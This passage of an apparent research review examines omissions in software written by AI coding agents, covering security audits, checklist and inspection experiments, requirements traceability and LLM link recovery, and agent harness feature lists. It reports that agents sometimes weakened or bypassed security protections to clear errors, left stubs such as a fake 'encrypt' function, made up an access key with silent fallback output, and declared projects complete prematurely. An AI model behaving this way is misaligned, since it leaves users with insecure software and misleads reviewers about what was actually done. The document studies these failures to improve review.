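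In another 50 cases (4.2%), the agent had marked a security task as temporary or unfinished and never returned to it. One login page contained a "TODO" comment about adding password verification later, and the application went online while the page still logged in anyone who entered a registered email address. The researchers rated 90% of the vulnerabilities in this group as high or critical.

A further 174 (14.7%) came from designs meant for a demonstration, some of which are stubs. One application had a function called `encrypt` that, like `send_confirmation` in the refund service, did not do what its name describes. It only converted secret login tokens to Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse.

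The first two groups make up 13.5% of the vulnerabilities, but the true share of omissions is probably much higher, because 63.4% fall in a broad class in which the agent or the user failed to recognise what security required. Some of these are omissions of necessary protections that nobody mentioned, while others are unsafe designs that the user asked for. In 100 other cases, an agent weakened or bypassed a protection to get rid of an error, so the fault lay in what it added or changed.

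### Missing access rules in Lovable applications

Deng and colleagues also cite a 2025 vulnerability in websites generated by Lovable, listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-48757 with a severity score of 9.3. The websites' databases had insufficient row-level security, the rules that set which users may read or change each row in a table, so people who had not logged in could access other users' data.

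To see why the sites would have seemed to work, suppose the refund service has a page where customers view their own refunds. The page requests only the logged-in customer's refunds from the database, so customers never see one another's records and the data look private. But only the page enforces this limit. If outsiders can query the database directly, they can retrieve every customer's refunds.

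Using the page as intended would not reveal this gap. A tester can find it by bypassing the page, sending a request while logged out or logged in as someone else, and seeing whether the database refuses. Someone can also compare the database's rules with a list of who should have access to what.

### When a missing limit counts as an omission

Tests on new applications suggest that agents handle some protections well and rarely attempt others. SecurityWeek reports that the security firm Tenzai had five agents build the same three applications from identical instructions. The 15 applications had 69 vulnerabilities in total. None had exploitable SQL injection (smuggling a database command into a form) or cross-site scripting (smuggling code into a web page), the two best-known types of input validation flaw. The agents did worse on authorisation, where no standard rule determines who should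 be allowed to do what.

This seems to conflict with Deng and colleagues' finding that more than half of the applications had injection flaws. Their category is broader than Tenzai's two types, and their applications had often been through dozens of changes. Each change gives an agent another chance to add an input without checking it.

Agents tend to leave out rate limits, which cap how many requests someone can send in a given time and so stop a program from trying thousands of passwords. Speakers at AppSec Day Israel (2026) described tests in which every agent failed to add login rate limits or security headers, which tell a browser to block certain attacks. According to their abstract, the agents "didn't even try" in almost all cases. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* also describes missing rate limits across several agents and projects.

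SecurityWeek reports that a scan by Xint found 434 exploitable flaws in agent-written code. Of these, 93 allowed attackers to overload an application because limits were missing, and 88 involved authorisation. More than half (238) were in a single application that existed before the agents worked on it, so this project may have shaped the ranking of flaw types.

Whether a missing rate limit is an omission error depends on where the software will run. In a small test by Amplifying, two agents built login systems in 12 sessions. None of the systems had rate limits or security headers, and nine accepted the single letter "a" as a password. Amplifying had deliberately left these protections out of its instructions. It points out that companies often enforce rate limits in a separate service in front of the application, and a company that already has such a service loses nothing if the agent adds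 no limit. The one-letter password is harder to excuse, because no outside service would normally correct it.

The agents' results also depended on the framework, the ready-made code on which they built the application. Both agents passed 92% to 96% of Amplifying's checks with one framework and 73% to 75% with another. About half of that difference came from protections that the first framework includes, which the agents did not have to add themselves.

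### Fifteen applications built by conversation

In tests current as of November 2025, DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications by repeatedly prompting five coding tools. It recorded hundreds of failures and grouped them into nine patterns. Some patterns are mainly incorrect implementations, such as a shop that applied a 10% discount to each item over $40 when the rule concerned the whole order. Others include omissions, such as an agent that never separated ordinary users from administrators, so ordinary users received answers based on private code.

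DAPLab does not report counts for each pattern, so its work cannot show how common omissions are, but one example shows how an application can hide them. In a journal application, a button was supposed to use an outside AI service to summarise the user's latest entry. The agent had made up an access key and never asked for a real one, so every call to the service failed. The application then displayed a stock sentence beginning "Today was a good day", which a user could easily mistake for a poor summary.

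In another example, the same button left "Generating..." on the screen indefinitely because the agent had written code to catch the error but not to tell the user about it. A user would soon complain about the stuck message, but might not question the stock sentence for weeks.

DAPLab contrasts such silent failures with traditional bugs, which it describes as visible. In Glass's study, however, people's omissions also tended to surface late, so the contrast overstates the difference between agents and people.

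### Omissions that never reach the record

Logs and rejections contain only the omissions that somebody noticed. If agents left out 100 required behaviours and got another 100 wrong, and developers noticed 30 of the missing ones and 80 of the wrong ones, the logs would contain 110 complaints. Omissions would make up half of the faults but only 27% of the complaints. These detection rates are invented, and none of the studies of real use measured the actual ones.

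The logs also leave out some faults because, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, developers often fix small mistakes themselves without telling the agent. The logs therefore certainly undercount omissions, but the share of all faults that are omissions could be too low or too high. The developers in the sample may not be typical, since they chose to publish their sessions. An experienced programmer who reads the code might notice a missing check that a shop owner would not.

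A user will notice a missing button the first time they need it, but a missing access rule may stay hidden until an outsider looks for it. Complaints therefore probably undercount security omissions more than any other kind.

An audit avoids that problem because the auditor looks for gaps even if no one has complained. But auditors such as Deng and colleagues look for protections that nearly every web application needs. They would notice that the refund service let strangers open requests, but not that refunds above 500 dollars skip the manager, because only the shop knows that rule. To count both kinds of omission in real use, researchers would have to collect each user's requirements before the agent starts and have someone else test the finished software against them.

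## Checklists and structured reading: experiments with human reviewers

A checklist can give a reviewer the independent list needed to notice missing work. For each item, the reviewer looks for the part of the work that satisfies it. If there is none, the reviewer has found an omission.

Some checklists are generic, with questions that suit almost any program. Others are derived from the requirements of one project. The refund service shows the difference:

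| Omission | Generic question | Item derived from the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| No manager's approval | Does the program check permissions? | A 900-dollar refund waits until a manager approves it |
| Email function is a stub | Does the program notify the user? | The customer receives an email after a refund |
| Earlier partial refunds ignored | Does the program check amounts against limits? | An 80-dollar order rejects a second 50-dollar refund |

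A reviewer who skims the code could answer yes to all three generic questions, because the program checks that the user is a member of staff, has a function called `send_confirmation`, and compares each refund with the price. The derived items are harder to pass by mistake. But a list derived from the shop's requirements would omit protections the shop never thought to request, and a generic question such as "Is there a limit on login attempts?" can reveal one of these.

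All the experiments in this section tested people, and in the software experiments people had written the documents or code under review. The results apply only by analogy to people who review an agent's work, and even less directly to models given a checklist.

### Fagan's inspections at IBM

Formal software inspections began at IBM in the 1970s. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a process in which about four people study a design or a piece of code separately and then go through it together. One of them, usually the programmer who will write the code, paraphrases the design aloud, covering every branch at least once. The team only looks for errors. The author fixes them afterwards, and a trained moderator makes sure every one is resolved.

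Participants prepare with a checklist of clues. Fagan's example checklist for design logic has 14 questions under "missing", four under "wrong" and one under "extra". One of the "missing" questions is whether the program checks every value that a keyword can take.

That emphasis suited the errors Fagan reported from the insurer Aetna, where two programmers wrote a COBOL program of 4,439 statements in 1975. Inspections found 82% of the errors discovered by the end of the program's first six months in use. About half of the errors found by inspection were logic errors, mostly missing logic.

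The 82% probably overstates how well inspections find omissions, because the total includes only errors that somebody noticed.

Fagan's data also don't isolate the effect of the checklist. In another IBM sample, inspected code had 38% fewer errors per thousand lines in later testing than code reviewed in a walk-through, a looser meeting run by the code's author. The walk-throughs had no checklists, but they also had no trained moderators, fixed roles or systematic follow-up. Porter, Siy and Votta (1995), in *A Review of Software Inspections*, found universal agreement that inspections detect defects, but considered it uncertain whether they are worth their cost.

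### Requirements documents read in three ways

Porter and colleagues tested the checklist separately in 1995. They had 48 graduate students, in teams of three, inspect two requirements documents, one for a system that monitors the water level in a steam generator and one for a car's cruise control. The researchers knew of 42 faults in the first and 26 in the second, none of them planted. Each student read alone for up to two hours, and the team then met to compile a joint list of faults. Porter and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies.

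Every reviewer received a list of fault classes, which included missing functionality and inconsistent information. The teams then used one of three methods:

- **Ad hoc:** reviewers had no other help.
- **Checklist:** all three reviewers received the same detailed questions, which the researchers had selected from several industrial checklists.
- **Scenarios:** each reviewer followed a step-by-step procedure for a different kind of fault. One looked for inconsistent data types, one for incorrect functionality, and one for missing or ambiguous functionality.

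The table shows the average share of known faults that the teams found.

| Reviewers and document | Ad hoc | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water level | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals, water level | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

Checklist teams did no better than ad hoc teams. Among the professionals, they did significantly worse, although that comparison included only four inspections per method. Porter and colleagues think the questions were too general and gave reviewers no strategy for answering them. For example, a reviewer who reads "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" still has to work out how to check.

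The ad hoc reviewers had some guidance from the list of fault classes. The experiment therefore shows that a long list of generic questions added nothing to a short list of classes. It doesn't show that reviewers do equally well without any list, and it didn't test a list derived from requirements.

Scenario teams found the most faults, although their procedures addressed only about half of the faults that the checklist covered. Their advantage may have come from having concrete steps to follow, from dividing the work instead of all looking for the same things, or from both. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it changed both factors at once. It also can't rule out that the scenario teams were more able, since teams that used scenarios in the first inspection had to use them again in the second.

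These figures combine omissions with other faults, so they do not show whether scenarios help reviewers find omissions in particular. Even the most relevant scenario covered both missing and ambiguous functionality. Because the faults were not planted, the researchers could count only the omissions they had noticed themselves.

In an average inspection by professionals, the team found another 5.0% of the known faults at its meeting but failed to record 6.7% that one member had already found. Porter and colleagues suggest that teammates may have talked the finder out of reporting some faults, and that the finder may have forgotten others. Written answers to a checklist could prevent some of that loss if someone compares them with the final report.

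Not every replication found an advantage for scenarios. *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio, 1997) compared the same three methods and found no evidence that scenarios were better.

### Reading as a tester, a designer or a user

In perspective-based reading, each reviewer reads a document from the point of view of someone who will have to use it. Basili, Green and colleagues tested three perspectives on requirements documents in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (1996). The tester writes a test for every requirement, the designer sketches a high-level design, and the user drafts a manual.

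This work can reveal an omission because the reader gets stuck. A tester who reads "a manager must approve large refunds" cannot write a test without knowing which refunds are large, and so discovers that the document lacks a limit. But the tester works through one requirement at a time, so if the document doesn't mention approval at all, there is no requirement for the tester to get stuck on.

One of the tester's questions is whether each requirement makes sense given the general description at the start of the document. Before the second run of their experiment, Basili and colleagues made sure that these descriptions were completely correct, so that readers had some basis for judging the detailed requirements. In real documents, the general description may be wrong.

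The participants were developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, 12 in a pilot study in 1994 and 14 in a second run in 1995. They reviewed documents with planted defects. The general documents described a cash machine and a parking garage, and the NASA ones described flight software. Everyone first used their usual method, which relied on types of concerns NASA had collected over the years, then learned one of the perspectives and applied it to other documents.

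Real team meetings would have required too many people, so Basili and colleagues simulated teams by combining the defects that three individuals had found.

| Run and documents | Usual method | Three perspectives | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, general | 44.3% | 52.9% | 0.066 |
| 1994, NASA | 30.1% | 31.3% | 0.434 |
| 1995, general | 48.2% | 62.4% | 0.0007 |
| 1995, NASA | 79.3% | 85.3% | 0.039 |

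The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the reading method had no effect. In 1995, the simulated teams did better on both kinds of document when they used the perspectives. Practice may explain part of the gain, because everyone used the new method second and no control group used the usual method twice.

Individual reviewers clearly improved only on the general documents in 1995, where they found 32.1% of the defects when reading from a perspective and 24.6% otherwise. Teams also gained from the variety of perspectives. In the cash machine document in 1995, reviewers reading as designers found 11 defects, including two that nobody reading as a tester or user found. The perspectives overlapped much more on the NASA documents, and Basili and colleagues thought procedures better suited to those documents would have helped.

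They do not report omissions separately. They suggest that a project prone to omissions could assign more reviewers to the user's perspective if that perspective proved best at finding them, but they leave that question to later research.

For code, *An Internally Replicated Quasi-Experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) provides the closest evidence. It reports three studies with 60 professional developers in all at Bosch Telecom. Teams that read the code from different perspectives found more defects than teams with checklists, and spent less effort per defect.

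### Checklists in code review

Today a single reviewer often reads a small change on a screen, without a team or a meeting. Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explicit Review Strategies Improve Code Review Performance?*, tested checklists in this setting and measured cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands. Participants reviewed code without help, with a checklist, or with a guided checklist that led them through the review step by step. Most had little or no code review experience.

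The guided checklist helped more in a simple review, and the ordinary checklist helped more in a complex one. Overall, Gonçalves and colleagues found no strong relationship between the guidance and the reviewers' performance. The checklist may reduce cognitive load, but reviewers with a higher load tended to perform better. They suspect that this is because most participants found few defects, so extra effort helped.

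Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) came closer to testing a derived list in *Less is More: Supporting Developers in Vulnerability Detection during Code Review*. In an online experiment with 150 participants, instructing reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find the vulnerability in the code. Reviewers who also received a security checklist did not do significantly better than those who received only the instruction, even when the researchers had tailored the checklist to the code change and its vulnerability.

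This result counts against the idea that more specific items always help. However, an experienced developer told to think about security already knows many of the things to look for. A reviewer told only to concentrate would not learn that refunds above 500 dollars need approval. A derived list probably helps most with rules like this, which the reviewer could not have known. Braz and colleagues did not test such rules.

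### Surgery: the same checklist with different results

Studies of surgical checklists are much larger and measure outcomes that matter more than a count of defects. Many items on these checklists also guard against omissions, such as failing to give an antibiotic or count the sponges.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) studied the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist. Surgical teams go through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room. At eight hospitals in eight countries, the study compared 3,733 patients treated before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 treated afterwards.

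The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. Teams also left out fewer safety steps. They completed all six of the steps the study tracked for 34.2% of patients before the checklist and 56.7% afterwards.

The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist. Staff may have been more careful because they knew about the study, or care may have been improving anyway. In the four hospitals in high-income countries, the fall in deaths from 0.9% to 0.6% was small enough to be due to chance.

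Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) found a much smaller effect in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*. They compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, performed in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist.

| Study | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
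| Eight hospitals, 2009 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario, 2014 (adjusted) | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The odds ratio for death was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03), so the Ontario data are compatible with a fall of up to a fifth in the odds of death, or with no fall, but not with the near-halving seen in the eight hospitals.

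One explanation is that Ontario's hospitals issued the checklist without fully adopting it. At the eight hospitals in the first study, local teams introduced the checklist with lectures, written material or direct guidance. Ontario's government required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist, and they reported nearly complete use. But staff could have filled in the form without stopping to carry out the checks.

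Russ, Rout and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Variation in Use of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist in the Operating Room*, observed how surgical teams used the checklist at five English hospitals. On average, teams went through two thirds of the items. Some team members were absent in more than 40% of cases, and the team failed to pause or concentrate on the checks in more than 70%.

Poor adoption may not be the whole explanation, because Ontario's death rate was already about half that of the eight hospitals, which left less room for improvement. The Ontario study did not observe how staff used the checklist, so it cannot separate the effects of poor adoption and a low starting death rate.

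Basili and colleagues saw a similar problem with adoption. Their less experienced participants seemed to follow the assigned perspective more closely, while experienced ones were more likely to return to their usual methods. "I reverted to what I normally do," one of them said. A software team that adds a checklist to its review form should expect some reviewers to do the same, even if they tick every box.

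### Objections to checklists

A reviewer can tick "large refunds need approval" without opening the code. A team can make this harder by replacing the tick with a question that demands evidence, such as "Which part of the code holds a 900-dollar refund, and who can release it?" A reviewer of the refund service would look for an answer and find none. Perspective-based reading has a similar advantage, because a reviewer reading as a tester who skips a requirement has no test to show for it. Parnas and Weiss proposed this kind of review, in which each reviewer has a specific purpose and a specialised questionnaire, and Porter and colleagues used the idea as the starting point for their scenarios. None of the experiments described here compared ticks with written evidence, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

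A checklist can leave out items that nobody thought to list, just as Krentsel and colleagues argue that recorded requirements can be incomplete. It could even cause reviewers to miss more if they stop looking after the last item. The 1995 scenario experiment offers some reassurance, since Basili and colleagues report that scenario readers were no less effective at finding faults outside their assigned class.

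Teams can also extend their lists over time. Fagan recommended building the list from errors found in a trial inspection and amending it with experience. IBM's *Inspections in Application Development* (1977) told each installation to tailor its own checklists. These changes help catch mistakes that recur, but not violations of a rule the team has never mentioned.

Reviewers' attention fades as they work through a long checklist. Fagan observed that most inspection teams found fewer errors after about two hours, and advised at most two sessions of that length per day. A checklist derived from a project's requirements grows with the project. The projects in Zeng and colleagues' benchmark have about 58 requirements each, so at five minutes per requirement, one reviewer would need nearly five hours per project.

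Shortening checklist items may help some reviewers and hinder others. In *The Impact of Background and Experience on Software Inspections*, Carver (2003) reports signs in earlier data that too much detail led experienced inspectors to find fewer defects, while less experienced inspectors needed the detail to fill gaps in their knowledge.

Another option is to divide the list, as the scenario teams did, so that each reviewer checks fewer things more carefully. Three reviewers could each take about 19 of the 58 requirements and finish in one two-hour session. The total effort stays the same, but only one person checks each requirement, so there is no second reviewer to catch what a careless one misses.

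## Requirements traceability: experiments, project data and safety standards

A reviewer checking a list of requirements has to find the code for each one, but often nobody records its location. Traceability means keeping that record, with an identifier for each requirement, such as R4 for the manager's approval.

### A matrix for the refund service

The usual definition of traceability, which Rempel (2016), in *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability*, quotes, is the ability to follow a requirement both forwards and backwards. Forward links lead from a requirement to its code and tests. Backward links lead from a piece of code or a test to the requirement that explains why it exists. A traceability matrix shows these links in a table. For the refund service and the agent's five tests, it might look like this:

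| ID | Requirement | Code | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Staff can open a refund request | Request form | Opens a request for a real order |
| R2 | Reject unknown order numbers | Order lookup | Tries an order number that does not exist |
| R3 | Log every refund | Refund log | Reads the log after a refund |
| R4 | A manager approves refunds above 500 dollars | – | – |
| R5 | Send a confirmation email | `send_confirmation` | Checks that the function returns "sent" |
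| R6 | Allow partial refunds up to the price paid | Amount check | Refunds part of an order once |
| R7 | Round to the nearest cent | Rounding function | – |
| R8 | Accept claims for 30 days | Request form, payment module | – |

Reading forwards exposes the missing approval, because R4 has no code. The email stub is harder to notice, because its row is filled in and the agent's test passes. A test derived from the requirement would check the customer's inbox and fail.

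The rounding function passes the check for code links even though it rounds incorrectly. R7 still lacks a test, but the agent could complete the row with a test that expects the wrong amount.

Counting the filled cells in the last column gives the requirement coverage. *When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022), a report on a large telecommunications company, describes links between requirements and tests as necessary for measuring this kind of coverage.

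Reading the matrix backwards means starting from the code and asking which requirement each part serves. This would expose a voucher that nobody requested. It can also expose a missing requirement. If the agent had added a check that refunds go to the person who paid, that check would have no row in the matrix, and the shop should add the requirement instead of deleting the code.

A link records somebody's claim that a piece of code addresses a requirement, but it doesn't show that the code meets the requirement. An empty cell gives people a reason to check for an omission, though a programmer may have built the approval step and forgotten to record it.

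### Maintenance tasks with and without links

Mäder and Egyed tested whether links help people change existing software. Their 71 participants worked on two real programs: GanttProject, which schedules projects, and iTrust, which manages medical records. Each program had four tasks. The GanttProject tasks were bug reports, and the iTrust tasks came from changes between versions of its use cases, which describe how someone uses the software. Participants did half the tasks with links and half without. They sketched their solutions on paper because the experiment was meant to test problem-solving, not programming skill.

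According to Mäder (2015), in *The benefits of traceability during software implementation*, participants with links worked 24% faster and produced 50% more correct solutions. The tool vendor itemis, in *benefits from requirements traceability when maintaining software systems*, gives the figures behind these percentages, which cover 461 completed tasks:

| | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
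| Average time per task | 889 seconds | 678 seconds |
| Correct solutions | 50% | 74% |

The "50% more" is therefore an increase of 24 percentage points.

The experiment did not measure omissions directly. The researchers graded each solution as incorrect, partly correct or fully correct. A partly correct solution might leave out a necessary change or make a wrong one, and the published percentages do not separate the two. The participants also did not deliver working software. Their links led to existing code that they needed to change, so the experiment did not test whether a matrix helps people notice that a requirement has no code.

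Some of the benefit may have come from how the tool displayed the links. Clicking one opened the right file and highlighted the relevant part. All but two participants felt the links had helped them, though one said they were sometimes confusing.

Javed and Zdun (2014), in *The Supportive Effect of Traceability Links in Change Impact Analysis*, came closer to counting omissions. In two experiments, they gave 107 students seven planned changes to a program that passes messages between other programs. The students had 90 minutes to list every component and class (a unit of code) that each change would affect. A randomly chosen half also received links between the components in the program's design and the classes that implement them.

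| | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Affected items found, first experiment | 39% | 63% |
| Affected items found, second experiment | 29% | 59% |
| Listed items that were correct, first experiment | 54% | 69% |
| Listed items that were correct, second experiment | 33% | 64% |

Students without traceability links missed 61% of the affected items in the first experiment and 71% in the second. Students with links still missed 37% and 41%. A programmer who overlooks an affected class will probably leave out a change it needs, much as agents in the WideSWE benchmark failed to recognise that a second repository needed work.

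However, the students only listed what a change would affect and did not make the change. The links started from the design, not from requirements. In the second experiment, which used a larger program, the students without links said they had too little time, which may also have contributed to the difference. Javed and Zdun acknowledge that their tasks could have favoured the students with links, but don't consider this a serious problem.

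### Defect rates in open-source projects

In both of these studies, the researchers supplied the links. In a follow-up study, which Mäder summarises, Rempel and Mäder examined links that real projects already had. They divided medium to large open-source projects into components. For each component, they measured how far the existing links would support a particular development activity and compared this with the number of defects.

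The relationship was statistically significant, and Mäder concludes that traceability improves the quality of the software. His summary does not give the size of the effect or the number of projects.

The causal conclusion is less certain than in the experiment, because nobody assigned components at random to have good or bad links. Careful programmers may record more links and make fewer mistakes. A component that changes often may have more defects and more outdated links, even if the links do not affect the defects. Comparing components within one project avoids some differences between teams, but not these differences between programmers and between components.

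The defect counts also combine missing code with wrong code, and they include only defects that somebody found. If better traceability links help a team find more of its omissions, the recorded defect rate could rise at first. So neither of the best-known studies of traceability shows how many omissions it prevents.

### Aviation software: requirements first, then coverage

*ReqToCode* (Schlathölter, 2026) explains that standards for aircraft, cars and medical devices require teams writing safety-critical software to trace every requirement to its implementation and verification, and to demonstrate this in an audit. The aviation standard is DO-178C.

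Under DO-178C, the team first writes tests from the requirements, including tests with abnormal inputs. It then measures how much of the code those tests run, which the standard calls structural coverage rather than code coverage. The standard requires stricter measures of coverage for software whose failure would do more harm.

*Structural Testing* recommends the same order. If the requirements' tests leave some lines unused, someone has to find out why. There may be a test missing, the requirements may be incomplete, or the code may serve no purpose. Applied to the refund service, the two checks find different gaps:

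| Is the requirement written down? | Does the code exist? | Example | What exposes the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Manager's approval | A test of a 900-dollar refund |
| Yes | Yes, but it is wrong | Rounding | A test that expects 1.999 dollars to become 2.00 |
| No | Yes | Error handling that no requirement mentions | Structural coverage, if the tests do not run it |
| No | No | A daily refund limit that the shop forgot to request | Neither |

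Coverage doesn't find all the code that lacks a requirement. If the service gives a voucher with every refund, any test that makes a refund will run the voucher code. A backward link check would find the voucher code, because no requirement calls for a voucher.

The last row of the table is the requirement gap that Krentsel and colleagues describe.

Schlathölter argues that teams must be able to explain, review and trace machine-written code to the same standard as handwritten code. He cites no passage in DO-178C or any other standard for this. He reasons that faster code generation widens the gap between the code and the traceability record.

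Requiring traceability links does not guarantee that they are good. Rempel describes an analysis of traceability records that companies had submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration for medical device approval. All the companies had tried to follow the agency's guidance, but almost all the submissions had serious deficiencies, such as missing links, redundant links, and links with unclear purposes.

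### Cost and decay

Someone has to create each traceability link and update it whenever the requirement, code or test changes. Schlathölter cites a study by Ruiz and colleagues in which 80% of 55 practitioners named cost as the main barrier to using traceability. Rempel calls current practice a "desultory ad-hoc effort" that teams often leave until the end of a project.

Outdated traceability links can hide omissions. Suppose the matrix links R4 to an approval step in the refund service, and an agent later drops that step while rewriting the payment module. If the matrix is in a spreadsheet, deleting the code does not change it, so R4 still appears to have code. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* showed that this kind of loss is a real risk for software that agents revise repeatedly.

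Programmers sometimes put the identifier in a comment next to the code instead, where it can be deleted along with the code. But Schlathölter points out that nothing checks such comments, so one with a misspelled identifier or a withdrawn requirement can stay in the code indefinitely.

He proposes that a program generate a small piece of code, called a Traceable, for each requirement on the official list. Programmers refer to the Traceable in the code and tests that deal with the requirement. If the team withdraws the requirement, the references first produce warnings and later stop the software from building. A report can list the requirements that no code or test refers to. If an agent deleted the approval step and its references, R4 would appear on that list.

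Schlathölter illustrates the idea with an example and does not test it on a real project. The technique would make broken links easier to find, but it cannot verify that a link is correct. For example, the email stub could refer to the Traceable for R5, and the service would still build without a warning.

### Language models that recover links

Many projects have no usable links between requirements and code, and agents typically produce code without them. Agents' descriptions of their own pull requests are not a reliable substitute because they do not always match the changes, according to earlier research cited in *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2026). Researchers have therefore tried to recover links automatically from the text of the requirements and the code.

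*R2Code* (2026) formally defines the task as selecting the true links from all the pairs in R × C, where R is a set of requirements and C is a set of code files or functions. The iTrust program has 131 use cases and 226 code files, which make 29,606 pairs. Only 286 of these, about 1%, are true links according to the benchmark.

Precision is the share of a tool's proposed links that are true, and recall is the share of true links that the tool proposes. A tool that proposed every possible link in iTrust would have 100% recall and about 1% precision.

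Banerjee and colleagues compared several methods on three programs: iTrust, a tourism program and a program that controls drones. All the methods in the table below used GPT-5, released in August 2025. An established method, LiSSA, first picks the 20 files whose text is most similar to the requirement, then asks the model about each one separately. It can't recover links to files it doesn't pick, and in iTrust the files it picked covered only 53% of the true links.

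The newer methods give the model all the code at once. A cautious prompt asks which files are linked to the requirement, and an inclusive prompt adds an instruction to prefer false links to missed ones. In one variation, a critic agent looks for false links and another agent revises the list. In another, two agents argue for and against the links and a third decides.

| Method | Precision | Recall | False links per iTrust use case |
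|---|---|---|---|
| LiSSA, cautious prompt | 43.6% | 42.3% | 2.3 |
| All code, cautious prompt | 43.5% | 50.4% | 3.3 |
| All code, inclusive prompt | 17.8% | 80.9% | 14.3 |
| All code, inclusive prompt, then a critic | 26.9% | 66.5% | 8.5 |
| Debate, inclusive prompt | 24.5% | 71.0% | 9.8 |

Precision and recall are averages over the three programs. The last column shows the average number of false links per use case in iTrust, which has 131 use cases. The average number of true links per iTrust use case is 2.2.

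One use case in the tourism program shows why tools miss links. A tourist submits feedback on a site, and the program checks the feedback, saves it and adds the site to a list of places visited. The benchmark links this use case to six files. With the cautious prompt, GPT-5 found four of them, most of which had names or comments worded like the use case. It missed a file in which only 30 of 281 lines dealt with checking the feedback, and another that did not mention feedback or visits. It also proposed four false links.

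Names can mislead a model too. Banerjee and colleagues warn that it may link a requirement about tourists' data to a file called `Tourist.java`, which only contains an on-screen form. A model could similarly link a requirement for a confirmation email to a stub called `send_confirmation`.

Other studies have found incomplete recovery. *TraceLLM* (2026) reports recall of roughly 60% to 70% and concludes that people still need to supervise the process. In *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability* (2025), language models had high precision but a recall of only 47% to 75%. That study started from documentation of the code, which may be easier to match than requirements written before the code existed. These results concern particular programs and models, so newer models may do better.

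### Why a false link can hide an omission

Researchers who build these tools usually try hardest to avoid missing true links. *Synergistic Enhancement of Requirement-to-Code Traceability* (2025) gives the common reason, that missing a true link is typically worse than proposing a false one. This makes sense for someone planning a change. A missed link may make them forget to update a file, while a false one only makes them open a file they did not need.

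When a reviewer is looking for unimplemented requirements, a false link can do more harm than a missed one. If the tool misses every link for a requirement that the code does implement, the requirement's row in the traceability matrix is empty, and the reviewer loses some time finding the code. If the tool gives a false link to a requirement that nobody implemented, the row looks complete and the reviewer may never search. This harm occurs only when every link in the row is false, because a false link added to correct ones doesn't change whether the requirement appears to be implemented.

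Suppose a project has 100 requirements and nobody has built ten of them. These figures are invented to compare a cautious tool with an inclusive one:

| | Cautious tool | Inclusive tool |
|---|---|---|
| Built requirements left without a link | 20 of 90 | 2 of 90 |
| Unbuilt requirements given a false link | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Empty rows to search | 29 | 4 |
| Omissions found by searching them | 9 | 2 |

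The inclusive tool recovers more true links and leaves less to search, but a reviewer who trusts its links will miss eight omissions.

The iTrust results suggest that this could happen often. Even with the cautious prompt, GPT-5 proposed 3.3 false links per use case. If these were spread at random, only about 4% of use cases would receive none. False links probably cluster around features that exist, because related files resemble one another, so more of the unbuilt use cases would receive none. Banerjee and colleagues' scores count individual links, so they don't show how often this happens. The benchmark has no true link for 26 of the 131 iTrust use cases, and a better test for omissions would be how many of those 26 a tool leaves without links. Someone would first have to check that the code lacks those features, because the benchmark may just be missing some links.

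The argument also depends on how well people check the proposed links. *TraceLLM* assumes that an analyst will review them and discard the false ones. If the analyst does this well, an unbuilt requirement ends up with an empty row, and the inclusive tool's only harm is the extra work. But 1,874 of the 2,119 links the inclusive prompt produced for iTrust were false, and reviewers who tire of a long checklist could easily tire of checking these links too.

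*Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability* describes "phantom links" to code that the documentation mentions but that is not among the files the model received. A program can reject these by checking whether the linked file is among those files. This check would miss a false link from the requirement for a manager's approval to the code that checks whether a user is a member of staff. A hurried reviewer might accept that link too, because the code exists and concerns permissions. Trying a 900-dollar refund would show that the link is false.

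## Trials of completion controls on coding agents

Researchers have tested checklists and traceability links mainly on people. Developers now build similar controls into the harnesses of coding agents to keep an agent from stopping before the work is complete. A convincing trial would run the same agent on the same jobs with and without the control, then count the requirements left out. Very few published trials do this. Most compare two versions of a control, score overall quality instead of omissions, or have no comparison.

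### Feature lists that start as "failing"

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* (November 2025) describes a harness for jobs that take several sessions, each of which starts with no memory of the last. Agents on such jobs tended to attempt the whole application at once, or to see that some work existed and consider the project complete. Anthropic's remedy was a list of features that the agent has to work through. A summary of the post, Seven Mental's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, sets out the loop:

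1. An initializer agent expands the user's request into a list of features. For a copy of the claude.ai chat website it wrote more than 200, such as opening a new chat, sending a question and seeing a reply. Every feature starts as "failing".
2. The initializer also writes a script that starts the development environment, and a file for progress notes.
3. A coding agent begins a new session, reads the notes and the history of code changes, and picks one failing feature.
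4. It builds the feature and tries it in a web browser, as a user would.
5. If the feature works, the agent changes that feature's "passes" field and saves the code. It may not edit the rest of the list.
6. The next session takes another feature.

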